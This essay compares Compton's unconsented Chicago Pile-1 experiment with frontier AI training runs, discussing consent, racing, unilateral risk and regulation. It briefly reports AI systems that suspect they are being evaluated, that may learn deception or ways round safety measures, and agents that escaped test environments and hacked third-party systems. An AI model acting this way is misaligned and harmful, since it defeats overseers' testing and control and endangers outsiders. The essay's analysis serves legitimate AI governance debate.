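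No court could have helped in 1942, because nobody who might have sued knew about the pile. But Hutchins could have looked for the same signs a court would, and as a former law school dean he was well qualified to do so. This is a good answer to Compton's claim that Hutchins couldn't make an independent judgment.

### Does the good outcome vindicate Compton?

Fourteen years after the pile had worked, Compton wrote that a refusal "would have been wrong." In November 1942 he could have said at most that a refusal would probably be wrong.

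The successful run is very weak evidence that the risk was small. A safe run was 99.99% likely if the chance of a disaster was 1 in 10,000, and still 99% likely if the chance was 1 in 100, which would be unacceptable in a residential district. The main evidence that the risk was small is the physics, including the measurements Fermi had before the run.

The consequences of other project leaders following Compton's example also matter. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb were experts too, and their mistake spread fallout to inhabited islands.

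Even if the risk was negligible, the outcome can justify only the experiment, not the decision to keep it from Hutchins, since the pile would have worked just as well if he had known about it.

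## The comparison with companies that train advanced AI

Writers on AI have used Chicago Pile-1 for about twenty years, mostly to argue about how suddenly AI might improve or how well anyone understands it. Hutchins hardly appears in this writing. Nobody seems to have published an argument that uses Compton's decision not to tell him to draw conclusions about how AI companies behave, so anyone assessing that argument has to construct it first.

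### How writers on AI have used the pile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, was using the pile by about 2006 to suggest that an AI might jump in intelligence after crossing some threshold. He explained the idea more fully in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008). If an AI can improve its own design, each improvement may lead to others, and the average number it leads to corresponds to k. Adding very little to Fermi's pile raised k from just below 1 to just above it, and someone who assumed that layer 57 would behave much like layer 56 would have been badly wrong.

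Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact for a good reason. Physicists can measure k because one fission is much like another, but a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. A reader objected in a comment on the essay that Fermi had a precise mechanism and confirmed its predictions by experiment, while Yudkowsky had no model that could quantify his own predictions.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research.

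Taken literally, the analogy makes this figure less alarming than it sounds. A pile below critical multiplies the neutrons from an outside source by 1/(1 − k). If human researchers are the source and AI doubles the pace of their work, k is 0.5, well below the critical value of 1. At 0.9, the pace would be ten times as fast. But the formula assumes that k stays fixed, and in AI research it may be rising. A doubling could also be an early stage of growth that is already self-sustaining, and nobody can yet tell which of these is happening in AI research, as Fermi could with his pile.

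Yudkowsky brought up the pile again in a later debate about how fast AI would take off, where he argued that the economy might grow at 5% a year right up to the moment AI killed everyone. *If Anyone Builds It*, the online supplement to a 2025 book he co-wrote, comes closest to addressing the question of consent. It notes that Compton avoided asking the university president because the president would have had to refuse. It makes no moral judgment, since that would require a closer look at the options people had, and draws a different lesson: "Disaster was avoided by understanding, not by safety theater." It argues that inspectors and handbooks would not have helped people who didn't know why the bricks were getting warm, and that AI developers understand their systems far less well than Fermi understood his.

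The point about AI seems right, but the contrast between understanding and procedure is overstated. The physicists planned about 75 layers based on their understanding, but stopped at 57 because of their routine nightly measurements. An inspector who knew no physics could have insisted on that routine and asked Fermi to write down each prediction before anyone moved the rod.

Other writers mention the gamble but not who agreed to it. Thompson, a reader in Indiana, compared the pile with AI in a 2025 letter to The Washington Times and called the pattern "technological Russian roulette". The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligent system, according to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. He took the name from the safety calculations before the first atomic bomb test,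 not from the pile.

### The argument from consent

The strongest version of the argument does not depend on the experts being wrong about the risk. Compton judged that a danger to other people was acceptable, expected a refusal if he asked, and pointed to a race with Germany. On this view, he still wronged those people because the decision was partly theirs. By the same reasoning, leaders of frontier labs wrong the people they endanger when they begin a training run that they believe carries some chance of catastrophe and say that rivals would otherwise get there first.

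UChicago News' *First nuclear reactor explained* says people still debate whether Hutchins knew the experiment would take place. The argument doesn't depend on the answer, because even if he knew, he had no chance to refuse.

The part of the analogy about expecting a refusal fits the labs badly. It is public knowledge that they train AI models, and some of their leaders are asking for limits. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described executives and researchers urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one understands the stakes. Compton never asked anyone to stop him. But asking for a general rule is different from asking permission for the next training run, and the labs have kept training in the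 meantime.

Because the public knows that companies are developing AI, people who object can also campaign, vote and go to court, chances that the residents of Hyde Park never had. But they can oppose only the dangers they hear about, and companies keep many details of their training secret.

### Theory and measurement

Fermi predicted each reading before the rod moved. AI developers can similarly predict one quantity, a model's average prediction error. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted this error for the finished model from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But developers can't tell from that number whether a model will be able to break into computers or will deceive its users.

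Developers mostly find out what a model can do by testing it during or after training. This is more of a problem if a model can be dangerous before release. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that it can, because it may learn to deceive or to get round safety measures during training, and someone may steal it before the company sells it.

A partial theory can be less reliable than it seems. Nielsen (2026) opens *Which Future?*, a talk on superintelligence, with the Castle Bravo test, whose fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. One wrong assumption was enough to cause the accident, even though the designers knew far more about their bomb than AI developers know about a new model.

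Measurements of an AI model are also harder to trust than neutron counts, because a model, unlike uranium, can pick up signs that it is being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This doesn't prove that the suspicion improved its behaviour, but it does make good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

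### The worst case and the means of stopping it

The worst case in Chicago was a ruined neighbourhood, but some people building advanced AI think it could kill everyone. By Johnson's arithmetic, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is equivalent to 8,000 deaths, so a probability that sounds negligible for a reactor may be far too high for a training run. The supplement similarly says that Fermi's experiment could not have destroyed the human species.

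Many people doubt that AI could do this either. Even if they are right, a weaker form of the consent argument still applies, since smaller harms also fall on people who had no say. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport calls the labs' experiments reckless and wants outside intervention, though he rejects the idea of superintelligence altogether.

A training run is physically easy to stop. The company can switch off the computers, and it usually has saved copies from earlier in the run to go back to. It doesn't have to act within two seconds, as an operator inserting a control rod into a pile might. Knowing when to stop is harder, because developers can't calculate a threshold in advance the way the pile's builders calculated the fifty-sixth layer.

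Switching off the computers also cannot undo what a model has already done outside them. According to a December 2026 Reuters report, Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, got out of test environments and hacked other systems. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they affected third parties during testing. Fermi's pile could spread radiation if it failed, but it could not take actions of its own outside the laboratory.

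### A government project and private companies

Although Compton bypassed Hutchins, the experiment had a kind of public authority. Officials above Compton let it go ahead, and an elected government had decided to fight the war and try to build an atomic bomb.

AI companies answer mainly to their owners. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, and lists private development among the standard objections to nuclear comparisons. Other objections are that software is harder to inspect than uranium, that governments disagree about the dangers of AI, and that nuclear history is a single case that nobody can rerun with a different decision.

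Hatz replies that differences can make a comparison useful, and here the difference in sponsorship makes the consent problem worse for the companies. Compton could at least say that his superiors had weighed the risk against a national purpose. A company that cites a race with its competitors is partly describing its own commercial interest, although some of its leaders may sincerely believe the public would be worse off if a competitor won.

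### One project against several

In Chicago, one person's mistaken approval could have started one pile, but when several companies can each decide alone to train advanced AI, the most optimistic company decides for everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

Suppose a certain kind of training run is too dangerous, and five labs each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. To bring that chance down to 10%, each lab would have to be wrong only about 2% of the time.

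The labs' judgments are not really independent, because they read the same research and hire from the same pool. They may all be right or wrong together, and perfect agreement would bring the figure down to 10%. Competition raises it, since a lab that sees a rival start has a reason to follow. Stafford and colleagues modelled such races in 2022 and found closely matched competitors particularly dangerous, as Hatz recounts. In their model, spending on safety can even increase the risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

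If three of the five labs had to agree before any could proceed, the chance of a wrong decision to go ahead would fall below 1%, again assuming independence. But if four people can each veto a worthwhile experiment and each has a 10% chance of wrongly doing so, they will block it 34% of the time. This is a fair point in Compton's favour, since adding Hutchins to those with a veto would have made a mistaken refusal more likely.

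### Who can forbid a training run

No American official has a clearly established power to order a training run stopped, as Groves could have done with the pile.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their hacking abilities. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and according to Lawfare, the loudest public objection was that it would slow American developers in the race with China. The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing of the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models, where "development"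 includes training.

The government has since exercised considerable power over releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which ended public access to them until 1 July. Two weeks after the controls, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes the result as licensing without a statute, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary preapproval regime. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, that the administration had not released its framework and that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

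All of this concerned models that already existed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the government for acting only after Anthropic had deployed the model, apparently in response to a report from Amazon on how to get round the model's safeguards. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog casts doubt on whether export-control rules fit the case. A government willing to stretch the law this far might also try to stop a training run, but it would first have to know about it.

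The European Union has clearer rules. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, Kierans and colleagues note, so some duties depend on the training itself. But these powers do not require a company to ask permission before it trains a model.

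The agent incidents may show how far the act reaches. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption exempts such testing, The Next Web reported in October. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could dispute for years whether an agent that breaks out of a test has entered real-world conditions.

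California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law doesn't give the state power to refuse permission. Courts can act after harm has occurred, and they can find a company at fault even if it followed its industry's usual practice. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owners at fault for not fitting a working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none.

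That leaves the companies' own policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 required safeguards during development for models that reached its highest risk level. It left the final decision to the company's leadership and allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models. Anthropic set that threshold, decided when it had been met, and can rewrite the policy. For now, the people best able to forbid a training run are the leaders of the company that wants to carry it out. Compton was in much the same position when he approved the site, although Groves outranked him.

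Klyman and Piliero suggest the smaller step of having countries notify each other when large training runs begin. This would be like telling Hutchins about the pile without giving him a veto. They borrow the idea of notification from a Cold War agreement under which American and Soviet ships gave warning of dangerous manoeuvres.

### The companies' replies

The companies disclose much more than Compton did. They publish safety policies and test results, and they let outsiders examine some of their work. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its November assessment, and it publicly criticised the company's August risk report for understating how fast progress was accelerating. Nobody outside the bomb project could have done that in 1942. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Anthropic may well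 be sincere, but the public still has to rely on the company's decision about what to release.

Their other main reply is that if careful companies abstain, less careful ones will build the same systems. This argument is better than Compton's appeal to the German bomb in one way, because the rival labs plainly exist and are close behind. But a careful lab can still raise the total risk by taking part. Suppose a careless lab will go ahead whatever happens, with a 10% chance of disaster, and a careful lab's run would carry a 2% chance. If both go ahead independently, the total risk rises to 11.8%. The careful lab makes the world safer only if its work reduces the careless lab's risk to about 8% or less, for example by producing safety methods that the rival adopts or by winning customers who would have paid for the rival's next run.

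That could happen, and a company that makes this argument should be able to explain how. But any lab can claim to be the careful one, so outsiders need a way to check. The argument also gives no reason to avoid asking the government for permission. A company could tell a government what risk it expects from a training run and what it thinks rivals would do, and let the government decide. In the United States, however, no office is responsible for answering such a request.

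### Why a poll is not consent

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of U.S. adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll from September, cited by Our World in Data, found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

These figures make it hard for a company to claim that the public has quietly agreed, but they don't amount to a refusal either. Pollsters asked about AI in general, while consent concerns a particular act whose risks and benefits someone has explained. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might still accept a specific training run with good safeguards, or might reject one that most people would allow. The answers also aren't binding, so the companies could have carried on even if everyone in the survey had said "stop".

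Asking each person separately would be no better, because one refusal out of eight billion would end all AI research. People usually deal with shared risks by letting a legislature or regulator decide for them, under rules they can later change. An American regulator could do this for Americans, but a disaster of the kind the labs describe would also reach people in other countries, who had no part in choosing that regulator.
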